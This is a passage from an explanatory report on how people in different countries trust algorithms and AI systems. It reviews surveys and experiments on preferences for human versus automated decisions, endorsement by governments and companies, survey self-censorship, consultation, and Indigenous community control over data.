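Most people never see a system make dozens of decisions, so they have to rely on what others tell them about it and about the human alternative.

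Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of them with serious risks. They tested the effect of information by giving participants a short account of the human's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, both, or neither.

A strong majority preferred the human in every country. Pooled across the six, the information changed the share who did so as follows:

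| Information given | Change in the share preferring a human |
|---|---|
| The human's expertise | +3 points |
| The algorithm's data | −11 points |
| Both | −8 points |

The third figure is the sum of the other two, which suggests that people weighed each piece of information separately. Learning about the expert only slightly reduced the algorithm's gain. The effect of expertise was small, plausibly because people already assume a doctor or a judge is qualified, whereas many do not know what an algorithm bases its decision on.

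These averages do not show whether the information worked equally well in every country. An average of 11 points could mean 11 in each country, or 22 in three countries and none in the other three. The accounts also gave reasons to expect accuracy, such as a credit score drawing on millions of past loans, but they were not strictly track records because they did not report measured accuracy. An actual error rate might have had a larger or smaller effect.

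The starting preference for humans depends on the setting. In an earlier and highly preliminary study, *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), people were about evenly divided when they had no information, but shifted strongly towards the algorithm after a brief account of its data. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers preferred an algorithm in a range of typical situations, and that cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their choice. The serious risks in the six-country study may have pushed people towards humans.

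Among people in the six-country study who had had good experiences with algorithms, the preference for humans reversed once they read about the algorithm's data. They may have found the description more believable because it matched what they had seen. But they were not a random group, and people who like algorithms may remember their experiences more fondly.

### Which jobs people would give to AI

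People in different countries agree more about which tasks suit AI than about how much of it they want. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, collected in the summer of 2023. Overall, people were most willing to accept AI as a companion that helps with daily tasks, followed by someone to talk to about a minor mental health problem, a teacher for their child and, lastly, a doctor. But willingness varied between countries by nearly 30 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as trust in online information, optimism and anxiety.

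In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) report that people in the United Kingdom and Japan were fairly open to AI for routine government administration and less open to it for complex or discretionary decisions. Baseline support was higher in Japan.

Neither survey specified how good the human alternative was. One statement in the 35-country survey was "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor". Two people with the same opinion of AI could answer differently if one lived next to a good hospital and the other lived a day's journey from the nearest clinic. Some of the 30-point range may reflect such differences in access to human experts, though the survey cannot show how much.

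### Human and AI advisers in India and the OECD

In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) directly compared beliefs about humans and AI. They recruited 351 people from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and 302 from India. About three quarters of the OECD participants were in Europe and most of the rest were in North America.

Participants played the operator of a drone system that either rescued people or defended them against terrorists. They made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, in random order, and had 30 seconds for each. In some versions they received advice, and in others they could overrule a decision the expert had already made. The choices had no right answer, since one option might save more people on average while another gave a better chance of saving at least someone. Afterwards, participants rated how capable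 and reliable each expert was (capacity trust) and how sincere and ethical each was (moral trust).

| Average rating of the human minus rating of the AI | OECD countries | India |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | −0.52 | +0.24 |
| Moral trust | +0.63 | +0.65 |

OECD participants thought the AI was more capable than the human, while Indian participants thought the human was more capable, but by a smaller margin that is a tie in one of the study's comparisons. Both groups thought the human was more morally trustworthy, by almost the same margin.

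The mostly European and North American group did not doubt the AI's ability more than the Indian group did, which counts against the idea that algorithm aversion is peculiar to WEIRD populations. The preference for humans found in six countries doesn't settle the question either, because several countries can share a preference that is stronger in some of them.

Participants in both groups still followed the human and the AI about equally often, and in the first mission they went against the expert's advice almost half the time. For OECD participants, greater confidence in the AI's ability and greater confidence in the human's morals may have cancelled each other out. Participants had 30 seconds to decide, so they may also have paid more attention to the options than to the adviser.

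The Indian participants were about ten years older on average than the OECD participants, three quarters of them were men, and 81% had studied mathematics, compared with 36% of the OECD group. Agrawal and colleagues adjusted for these differences, and the results for trust held up. They could not adjust for recruitment, because all the Indian participants came from one online platform and all the OECD participants from another. The researchers also adapted the characters' names and appearance to each group, so the two groups did not see the same human expert. The Indian participants' answers could therefore reflect their opinion of local experts as much as their opinion of AI.

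The groups also disagreed about who should be held responsible for the outcome. On a scale from 1 to 7, Indian participants rated the AI's responsibility at 4.5 on average, and OECD participants rated it at 2.6. Indian participants also held the AI's programmers and sellers more responsible than OECD participants did. A bad track record might therefore do more damage to a system's makers in India, but the experiment included no visible failures to test this.

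### Accuracy, cost and human involvement in the UK

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) tested accuracy against other things people want, using a conjoint experiment with 2,143 UK residents in December 2019. Participants chose between two systems at a time for processing work visas or parking permits. For parking, half of them read that officials had little discretion over who got a permit, and half that they had a lot. The table shows how much each change to a system altered the chance that people would choose it, in percentage points.

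| Change | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Accuracy from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost from £10 to £1,000 | −20 | not tested | not tested |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Human share of the decision from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

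Accuracy and cost mattered most, although the right to appeal mattered slightly more than accuracy for parking permits that depended on an official's discretion. As in the Danish study of hospital AI, the size of each effect depends on the range of values tested. If the least accurate system had been right 95% of the time, accuracy would probably have looked much less important.

Giving humans a larger part in the decision made surprisingly little difference to the UK participants' preferences and did little to make up for poor accuracy. Where officials had a lot of discretion, participants preferred a 25% human share to none, but increasing it further did not raise support, perhaps because some people distrust officials. The preference for human decision-makers in the six-country study may therefore be weaker than it looks, because its participants chose between a human and an algorithm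 without the cost and accuracy figures that the UK participants saw.

The UK participants still did not know how often officials get these decisions right without software, so they had to guess whether a system would be an improvement. A system that is 80% accurate is better than officials who are right 70% of the time but worse than officials who are right 95% of the time. In a country where people guess differently about how accurate officials are, the same system accuracy could win more or less support.

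### Does the effect of a track record vary less than others?

There is some reason to think that a good track record earns trust more consistently across countries than explanations or endorsements do. A system that is often wrong is less likely to help anyone, so it would be surprising if people in any country trusted software more because it made more mistakes. But an explanation can reduce trust if it reveals a rule that people dislike, and so can an endorsement from an institution they fear.

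Better performance went with more trust in the three-country experiment by Chien and colleagues, and accuracy raised support in the UK. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, lists capability among the things that increase acceptance of AI. But even if performance raises trust everywhere, it may do so by very different amounts, and there is little evidence on this. Only Chien and colleagues varied performance that people could see in more than one country, and their participants were students from a single university in each. They reported testing whether the effect of reliability differed by country only for checking, where it did differ.

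The effect of performance on trust could well vary more across cultures when people only hear about the performance than when they see it themselves. A student who watches a target-finding system miss a target knows that it made an error, but an applicant who reads that a credit score is 90% accurate has to believe the bank. A published error rate might have a large effect on trust in a country where companies are usually honest about such figures and none where they are not, even if people in both countries care equally about accuracy.

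Testing the claim properly would take large samples. If better performance raised trust by a third of a standard deviation in one country and half that much in another, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each country, rather than the 120 Chien and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that half the people in each country are assigned to the better system.

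## The backing of governments, experts and makers

An applicant who can't check a bank's error rate may still trust its credit score because someone she respects has approved it. The effect of an authority's endorsement depends on what people think of the endorser, so a ministry's seal may reassure one applicant and worry another.

Obedience, familiarity and national loyalty can produce similar behaviour. A clerk who uses scoring software on her manager's orders is obeying, and may think the scores are worthless. A customer who trusts a score because he has dealt with it for years is relying on familiarity. Someone who trusts a system because a company from her own country built it is showing national loyalty, regardless of who approved it.

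Suppose trust in credit scores rises after Turkey's banking regulator approves them. If approval raises trust in a foreign lender's scores as much as in a Turkish lender's, national loyalty isn't the reason. If it also raises trust among people who have never borrowed money, familiarity with borrowing isn't the reason either. And if people privately think better of the scores, they are doing more than obeying the regulator. Checking private opinion matters most where power distance is high, because people there may go along with an official's wishes even when they disagree.

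### Two effects of distrusting officials

People who trust an institution may also trust a system it backs. This is an example of trust transfer, which Doney and colleagues call transference. Distrust can spread in the same way, so that people who think a ministry is dishonest also suspect its software. But distrust of officials can also make software more appealing. Someone who expects a welfare officer to take bribes or favour relatives may prefer software because it has no personal motive to do either.

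Both effects can occur in the same person. Here are some invented ratings, from 0 to 100, of how fairly officials and their software would treat an applicant:

| | Person who trusts officials | Person who distrusts officials |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide | 80 | 40 |
| The officials' software decides | 70 | 50 |
| Software's lead over officials | −10 | +10 |

The distrustful person thinks worse of the software because half of the distrust carries over to it, but would still rather face the software than the officials. A researcher who asked only about the software would conclude that distrust of officials reduces support for automation, while one who asked people to choose between the two would conclude that it increases support. Studies with seemingly conflicting results may therefore have used different questions.

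### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) looked for trust transfer among Chinese users of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and ChatGPT, an American one. They surveyed adults in mainland China between February and April 2025 and kept 405 of 476 questionnaires after attention checks. All respondents had used both a domestic and an international AI product in the previous three months. The published averages imply that about 65% were students, whose average age was 19. As with the opinion polls, results for chatbots may not extend to software that judges people.

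Participants rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 on cognitive trust (whether it is competent and reliable) and affective trust (whether they would confide in it and expect support from it). They also rated their institutional trust, which here meant confidence in the government's handling of AI. One statement was that the officials responsible for governing AI are trustworthy.

DeepSeek led by 0.08 points on cognitive trust and 0.26 on affective trust. Its lead was larger among people with more institutional trust. In the table, "lower" and "higher" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

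| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, lower institutional trust | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive trust, higher institutional trust | 3.81 | 3.62 | +0.19 |
| Affective trust, lower institutional trust | 3.20 | 3.11 | +0.09 |
| Affective trust, higher institutional trust | 3.68 | 3.25 | +0.43 |

At the lower level of institutional trust, DeepSeek's lead in cognitive trust disappears and its lead in affective trust is only about a third of the average. Institutional trust therefore statistically accounts for much of the domestic system's advantage. But the lower level is a score of 2.9, almost exactly the middle of the scale. People at that level were neutral about the government's handling of AI, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who actively distrust it.

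Trust transfer can't explain the whole pattern. People with higher institutional trust gave DeepSeek 0.45 points more cognitive trust, but they also gave ChatGPT 0.24 points more, although the Chinese government does not back ChatGPT and many users reach it only through workarounds such as virtual private networks. About half of the increase for DeepSeek may therefore reflect a general readiness to trust, or to agree with survey statements. For affective trust, the share is about 30%.

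National loyalty could explain some of the rest. Someone proud of China may trust both its government and its best-known chatbot, and Huang and colleagues suggest that users see domestic systems as symbols of national identity, though they did not measure pride separately. Trust in DeepSeek could also increase trust in institutions. One of the statements about institutional trust was that the government can mobilise resources for AI development, and people impressed by DeepSeek might agree with it more readily. A better command of Chinese is a less likely explanation, because it should raise every user's trust in DeepSeek, whatever they think of the government.

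### Facial recognition in four countries

Governments often operate facial recognition systems as well as endorse them. In *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) ran online surveys in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, with samples that resembled each country's internet users. About 6,500 people took part, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?*, and 67% of Chinese respondents welcomed or accepted the technology, compared with 47% of Americans and 38% of Germans.

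People in these countries who trust their government have generally been more willing to accept facial recognition in public places. This fits trust transfer, but a simpler explanation is that people who trust the police expect them to use the pictures responsibly when they run the cameras. These people don't need to rely on the government's assurance that the software works. A cleaner test of endorsement would be whether people accept the same cameras more readily after approval by a national standards body that never uses them.

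The ranking of countries is even weaker evidence, because the four differ in many ways besides trust in government. For instance, Chinese respondents may have had more everyday experience with the technology.

### Self-censorship in surveys

Some of the Chinese respondents may also have said they approved of facial recognition only because they thought criticism was unsafe. Political scientists estimate this kind of self-censorship with list experiments, which don't require anyone to reveal their answer to the sensitive question. Half the participants, chosen at random, see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added, such as "I support the government". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive one.

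*Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) used four list experiments in an online survey in China. Support for the regime was about 25 percentage points higher when people were asked directly. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90% of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments.

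The size of the gap varies among authoritarian governments. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) estimated support for Vladimir Putin in early 2015 at about 80%, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. They also found signs that lists can slightly understate agreement with any statement, sensitive or not, so part of the gap in other studies may come from the method.

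A bias of 25 points would cut Chinese acceptance of facial recognition from 67% to 42%, close to the German figure. That correction is probably too large, because giving an opinion about cameras is less dangerous than giving one about the Party. In *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, Kostka (2023) studied attitudes to facial recognition, contact-tracing apps and the social credit system, and classed up to 10% of Chinese citizens as "digital doubters", though an open survey can count only those willing to voice their doubts.

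Self-censorship could also distort the link between trust in government and trust in a system. If some cautious participants in the chatbot survey thought it wise to praise both the government and DeepSeek, a celebrated Chinese product, their answers would strengthen the correlation between institutional trust and DeepSeek's lead even if they trusted neither. But everyone in the sample had admitted to using an international AI product, so they may have been less cautious than most people.

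### Automated public services in three European countries

Trust in government does not always extend to the automated systems it uses. In *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024) found that the people who trusted their institutions most were the least keen on automated public services. The researchers surveyed 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden in autumn 2021 about three imaginary systems. One sorted job seekers into groups for training and support, another predicted which children were at risk of harm at home, and the third used facial recognition to pick out people for the police to stop and search. Participants rated each system on statements about qualities such as efficiency and fairness, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 4.

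| | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Predicting risk to children | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Facial recognition for the police | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

Each country was the most positive about one of the systems, though the differences were small.

Within the countries, people who had more trust in institutions such as parliament, the police and the courts tended to view the systems more negatively. For systems that sort job seekers, this link was significant in Germany and Estonia but not in Sweden. This may be because people who trust their officials see less need to replace them. If so, the finding supports the idea that distrust of officials makes people more favourable to automated systems.

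The method of analysis could also hide a positive effect of institutional trust. Kaun and colleagues adjusted for whether people thought automated decisions were suitable in settings such as state administration and health care. This belief is close to the attitude they were trying to explain, and trust in institutions may be one of its causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more point of institutional trust raises belief in suitability by 0.5 points, and that each point of that belief raises support for the system by 0.6. Trust would then add 0.3 points of support through this belief. If it also reduced support by 0.1 in some other way, its total effect would be +0.2. Adjusting for the belief removes the 0.3 points, so the estimate would be −0.1.

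The scenarios also weren't set in a particular country, so participants may have connected them less with their own officials. Between 15% and 17% of the people invited took part, which is typical for online panels but low enough that those who answered may differ from those who didn't.

*Humans vs. AI* (2023) covers more countries in less detail. In its survey of 6,643 people in ten European countries, trust and political attitudes were generally associated with perceptions of AI, especially in the media. This is also a correlation, and it concerns existing opinions rather than responses to a new endorsement.

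### Turning to AI out of distrust

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, propose that people who distrust other people turn to AI because it seems more neutral or competent, a mechanism they call deferred trust. They gave 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university 30 situations in which someone needs guidance, such as wanting to know what year the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge. For each, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as the guide.

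Overall, the students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. They mostly chose AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. The researchers then used a machine-learning model to predict who would choose AI in three situations where it was the most popular choice. Students who had earlier reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it.

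However, the model predicted students' choices poorly. The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen student who picked AI above one who did not was 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63 in the three situations, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The other published measures imply that about four in five students picked AI in each situation, so guessing "AI" for everybody would have been right about 80% of the time. The model was right between 61% and 71% of the time.

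The forced choice is another problem. A student who would never consult a priest has only four guides left, and will pick AI for some questions where others would pick the priest, even if the student's opinion of AI is no higher than anyone else's. A student can also ask a chatbot about the light bulb without distrusting adults, who may just not know the date.

Above all, the study was about personal advice, and none of the guides was an official. To connect corruption with a preference for algorithms, researchers would need to compare people who have had to pay bribes with people who haven't, preferably in several countries. The closest comparative evidence comes from Germany and Estonia, where low institutional trust was linked to more favourable views of automated services.

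### When AI itself has authority

A system may not need an endorser if people already treat it as an authority. Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022), in *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459 in India. In the survey, 79.2% accepted decisions made by AI. The researchers call this AI authority, a legitimate power to influence what people do even without adequate evidence that the AI works.

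They found that four attitudes went with it: people had faith in AI, forgave its mistakes, blamed themselves when something went wrong and felt grateful for what it gave them. A borrower who blames herself for a wrong credit score is unlikely to complain, so the lender may never learn of the error. An official seal might add little to her already high trust, and could do harm if it made her even less likely to question the result.

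This attitude may not be common across India. In the drone experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, Indian participants thought the human expert was slightly more capable than the AI. The two studies used different systems and recruited different people, so either result might depend on the setting.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

A regulator's endorsement should count for more where people trust that regulator. The 37-country survey that Lippert describes included a question on whether China, the United States or the European Union would regulate AI responsibly. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people for it between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. China came first in Bangladesh,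 Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, and in the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

The result covers less of the world than some headlines suggest. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN acknowledges in *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) that the comparison of regulators involved only 12 countries and regions. A year earlier, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reported the reverse order in a different set of 25 countries, including nine EU members. The median share who trusted each to regulate AI was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Because the countries differ, the two surveys can't show how much opinion changed between them.

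Support from within the EU explains little of its strong result in 2025. The median was 54% in EU countries and 48% in the others. General opinion of a country probably matters more than knowledge of its AI rules. Moira Fagan, one of the Pew researchers, linked the 2026 figures for China to a recent rise in favourable views of the country in many middle-income nations.

People's trust in their own country's regulation varies even more. In 2025, only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans, the Pew Research Center reported, and 89% of Indians, according to the South African news site IT-Online. A government seal that relies on trust transfer would have much more trust to transfer in India than in Greece.

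Government backing could also divide people within a country. Among Americans, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. If federal approval raised trust in a credit score by ten points among Republicans and lowered it by ten among Democrats, the average effect in an experiment with equal numbers of each would be zero. In Europe, supporters of right-wing populist parties trusted the United States to regulate AI more than other people did, and trusted the EU less.

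Scientific bodies and professionals can vouch for a system too. Huang and colleagues cite cross-national research in which trust in AI varied with trust in scientific institutions, governments and companies. In medicine, a study cited by Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas found that doctors link trust in AI with trust in medical institutions. A patient may accept a diagnostic system because her doctor uses it, without knowing whether any regulator has approved it.

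### The companies behind the systems

Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes a 2024 survey of 11,259 people in twelve countries on six continents. Trust in AI was closely related to trust in the companies that develop and deploy it. In every country, people tended to trust AI more if they had good experiences with it or felt connected when using it. The role of other factors, such as how competent and independent people felt when using AI, varied more from country to country.

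Trust in AI is closely related to trust in its makers, but either could lead to the other. A company's name may earn trust for its products, or people may trust a company because its chatbot has served them well. If trust in the company comes first, a lender might gain from buying its scoring software from a well-known firm. Otherwise, the lender would do better to buy the most accurate software, whoever makes it.

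In some places, knowing who made a system may make people trust it less. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States that found distrust of both AI and the executives who promote it. In a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 47% of Americans distrusted their country to regulate AI. Distrust may have grown, but Americans may also think of different things when a question mentions "the government" instead of the United States.

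A reputation for ability isn't enough to make people trust a system's country of origin. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a Public First survey of 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most respondents now thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China still came behind on trust. This doesn't necessarily conflict with China's lead as a regulator in the seven middle-income countries, because the two polls covered different places and asked about different things.

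### What a randomly assigned endorsement would show

These findings about AI and its backers are all correlations or simple levels of trust. None comes from an experiment in which researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that an institution had approved a system. The Colombian researchers called their task an experiment, but they gave every student the same 30 situations. The list experiments used random assignment to measure honesty about politics, not the effect of an endorsement.

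People who trust their government differ from those who don't in many other ways. They may be richer, older or more trusting in general, and any of these could affect their view of a credit score. Randomly assigning people to groups with and without the endorsement would make the groups alike on average.

A good experiment would vary the endorser and the system's country of origin separately. Participants in China and the United States might read about a credit-scoring system made by a Chinese or an American company and approved by their own government, a scientific body or nobody. If people transfer their trust in a government to the systems it approves, their government's approval should raise trust in the foreign system too, especially among those who had said beforehand that they trusted the government. If national loyalty is the cause instead, trust should depend on the maker's country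 and not on the approval.

Testing whether machines appeal to people who distrust officials would take a different design. Researchers could give a random half of participants a true report of bribery in a welfare office, then ask everyone to rate the office's software and choose between the software and the staff. In the invented example of the two people with different opinions of officials, the report would lower the software's rating but lead more people to choose it. If the software's rating fell as much as the staff's, people would have no more reason to choose it than before.

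## Consent and a say for the affected community

A regulator's approval comes from outside the group that a system affects, while community consent comes from the group itself. Companies and governments often offer something weaker under a similar name. Suppose a bank wants to add rent payments and money transfers abroad to its credit score. The change would mostly affect recent immigrants, who have an elected association. The bank could give them a say in four ways:

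| Arrangement | What the bank does | Who can stop the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Asks each applicant to tick a box | Only the bank, though applicants can keep their own data out |
| Consultation | Asks the association for its views, then decides alone | Only the bank |
| A share in the decision | Gives the association seats on the committee that decides | The committee, which can outvote the association |
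| A right to refuse | Goes ahead only if the association agrees | The association |

Indigenous organisations often ask for free, prior and informed consent, which means a community agrees without pressure, before a project starts, and knowing what it involves. A bank that consults a community but can ignore its answer does not meet this standard.

### When members agree and their association objects

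Suppose nearly all immigrant applicants tick the consent box, but the association votes against the plan. The association may not share the applicants' views. Few members may have voted for its leaders, and a refusal could keep people from getting loans they want.

But members can also have good reason to tick the box and still support a collective refusal. Say the association has 1,000 members, and the bank gives each one who shares her data a discount of €50 a year. Each person's data also helps the bank predict how immigrants in general behave, which lets it charge every member 10 cents more a year. Whatever the others do, a member gains €49.90 by ticking the box. But if all 1,000 tick it, each gets €50 off and pays €100 extra, so everyone ends up €50 worse off. Only a collective refusal would prevent this. If the extra charge were 2 cents instead of 10, everyone would end up €30 better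 off, and a refusal by the association would hurt its members. Members have reason to tick the box in both cases, so the association can't tell from the number of ticks whether refusing would help them.

Data can also reveal things about people who never agreed to share theirs. *Protecting Māori data* (Watts and Kukutai, 2025) discusses familial searching, in which police look for a near match when a DNA sample has no exact match. The near match may come from a relative of the person who left the sample. In New Zealand, this disproportionately affects Māori adults because Māori profiles are overrepresented in the police databank.

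### Being denied a voice at work

The best comparative evidence on having a say comes from workplaces. In *Culture and Procedural Justice*, Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001) studied voice, or how much input people have in a decision. They expected people to mind a lack of voice less in cultures with high power distance, because people there think it normal for superiors to decide alone.

Two of their four studies were experiments. In one, 136 business students at Columbia University and 118 students in three Chinese cities imagined working for a company going through major changes. Some read that a new manager repeatedly consulted the staff, while others read that the manager announced decisions without asking anyone. The other experiment gave the same two versions to 183 American and 114 Mexican business students. Participants then rated how committed they would feel to the company.

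| Average commitment | Not consulted | Consulted | Effect of consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| China (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| United States (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Mexico (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

Consultation raised commitment in all three countries, but most in the United States. The national groups did not differ significantly in commitment when the manager consulted them. The effect was larger in the United States because Americans reacted more strongly to being left out.

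The other two studies measured voice without varying it. When 244 students in Germany and 206 in Hong Kong recalled a recent dispute, the correlation between having had a say and being satisfied with the outcome was 0.70 in Germany and 0.50 in Hong Kong. The last study covered 253 employees of a pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou, China. Among employees less accepting of hierarchy, those who felt they had more say were more committed and more satisfied, and their supervisors rated their work more highly, but none of these links was significant among employees more accepting of hierarchy. A comparison of national averages would miss this difference within one firm. *Voice or Consistency* likewise stresses that beliefs about power vary within countries as well as between them.

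Brockner and colleagues conclude that beliefs about power, not nationality as such, determine how much people mind a lack of voice. In all three comparisons between countries, the national difference was no longer significant once they accounted for each person's beliefs. The evidence is better in some studies than others. In the American and Chinese experiment, the questionnaire about power had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.26 within each country, so it barely distinguished between students. In the Mexican experiment, alpha was above 0.7 in both countries. The effects were also small, with differences in how people reacted to voice, whether by country or by belief, explaining between 1% and 4% of the variation in their answers.

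The published averages suggest another explanation for the national gap. Students also rated how far the manager tried to involve them. Consultation raised this rating by 2.46 points among the Americans and only 0.66 among the Chinese students, who read the story in English. In the other experiment it rose by 4.73 points among the Americans and 2.63 among the Mexicans, who read it in Spanish. Dividing the effect on commitment by the effect on perceived involvement gives:

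| | Rise in commitment per point of perceived involvement |
|---|---|
| United States and China | 0.38 and 0.50 |
| United States and Mexico | 0.32 and 0.38 |

By this measure, Chinese and Mexican students responded at least as strongly as Americans to the involvement they noticed. The calculation assumes that the manager's style affected commitment only by making students feel involved. Brockner and colleagues compared each student's perceived involvement with their commitment, and found a stronger link in the United States than in China, though not significantly stronger than in Mexico. But the experiments did not randomly assign perceptions, and a student who liked the imaginary company for other reasons may also have thought better of its manager. So the experiments don't show whether people in countries with high power distance care less about being consulted or notice less difference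 when a manager consults them.

Earlier findings also conflicted. Brockner and colleagues cite two studies in which voice was linked to fairness equally strongly in cultures with high and low power distance. They also describe an American experiment in which researchers told some students that having a say in how their work was graded was normal, and others that it was not. Having little say made grading seem less fair to both groups, but more so to those who thought having a say was normal. Expectations can therefore change within a single culture, and a law that gave communities a say over software might increase their demand for a say.

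### From a manager to a machine

The reasoning about expectations may also apply to software. Applicants who are used to putting their case may resent a credit score that gives them no chance to do so. But a manager can listen to an employee and will see her again the next day, whereas a bank would have to consult people while designing the software, usually before a particular applicant had any reason to take an interest. The experiments also measured commitment to an employer rather than trust in a tool.

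The manager made the final decision in every version of the story, so the results concern consultation, not a right to refuse. Power distance concerns how people relate to their own superiors. Members of a community who defer to their elders may still object when a foreign company makes a decision they think belongs to those elders.

### A say in government algorithms

In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) used a conjoint experiment with 1,213 American adults to test the effect of involving affected people. Each participant said whether each of five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme was acceptable, fair and efficient. The proposals varied at random in nine ways, including accuracy, transparency, oversight, human involvement and stakeholder engagement (the government involving people with an interest in the system).

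Haim and Yogev predicted that stakeholder engagement would improve people's opinion of a proposal, but the features they single out as key to public support are an explanation, proper notice, the option of a hearing and human supervision. Most of these help a person deal with a decision about herself, whereas engagement gives a group influence over the system. Accuracy mattered most for whether people thought a proposal efficient, while the policy area mattered most for whether they thought it fair or acceptable.

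The German conjoint studies of software for policing and health care had similar results. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, participants were willing to give up outsiders' involvement in the design for small gains in effectiveness. Power distance is fairly low in both Germany and the United States, so having a say should matter more to people there than in most countries.

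However, these averages could hide a strong demand for consultation in a small group. If 5% of respondents belonged to a community whose support dropped by 40 percentage points without consultation, and nobody else's support changed, the average effect would be only two points. To measure how much consultation matters to that community, researchers would have to recruit enough of its members to analyse their answers separately.

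### Communities that claim authority over data

Some communities claim the right to decide how data about them is used, not only to be consulted. The best-known statement of this claim is the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues set out in a 2020 paper. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. If a health agency wanted to train diagnostic software on a people's medical records, the principles would require that the software benefit that people and that they have authority over how the records are used. The agency would also have to show how it was serving the people's interests and put their rights and wellbeing first throughout. The principles are not law, and they leave each people to decide who speaks for it.

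Watts and Kukutai explain why Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, make a similar claim. Tikanga, the Māori values and practices for proper conduct, treats some knowledge as tapu (sacred or restricted), including whakapapa, the genealogy that connects people to relatives, ancestors and the natural world. Information about one person's descent is also information about the group's, so the group has an interest in who sees it. New Zealand's Privacy Act protects only individuals and does not explicitly recognise a collective right to privacy. Watts and Kukutai argue that individual and collective privacy rights are compatible, and propose a code that would require free, prior and informed consent for the use of sensitive Māori data, with independent Māori oversight. Regulations from 1995 set a partial precedent by providing for a group of Māori guardians to oversee the use of Māori women's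 data from the national cervical screening register.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built speech recognition software for the Māori language from recordings that volunteers contributed. The volunteers consented individually, and the broadcaster decides about later uses on behalf of the community. It describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its licence requires anyone who uses them to do so for the benefit of Māori, and it has refused to hand them over to outside companies. The volunteers' willingness to take part suggests that they trust Te Hiku Media, but they may also have wanted to help keep the language alive, whoever ran the project.

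### Facial recognition in New Zealand supermarkets

Māori had much less control when a supermarket group, Foodstuffs North Island, tested facial recognition in 25 stores between February and September 2024. The software compared every visitor's face with a watchlist of people who had behaved harmfully in the store. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the cameras made about 226 million scans, many of the same people. The software raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches.

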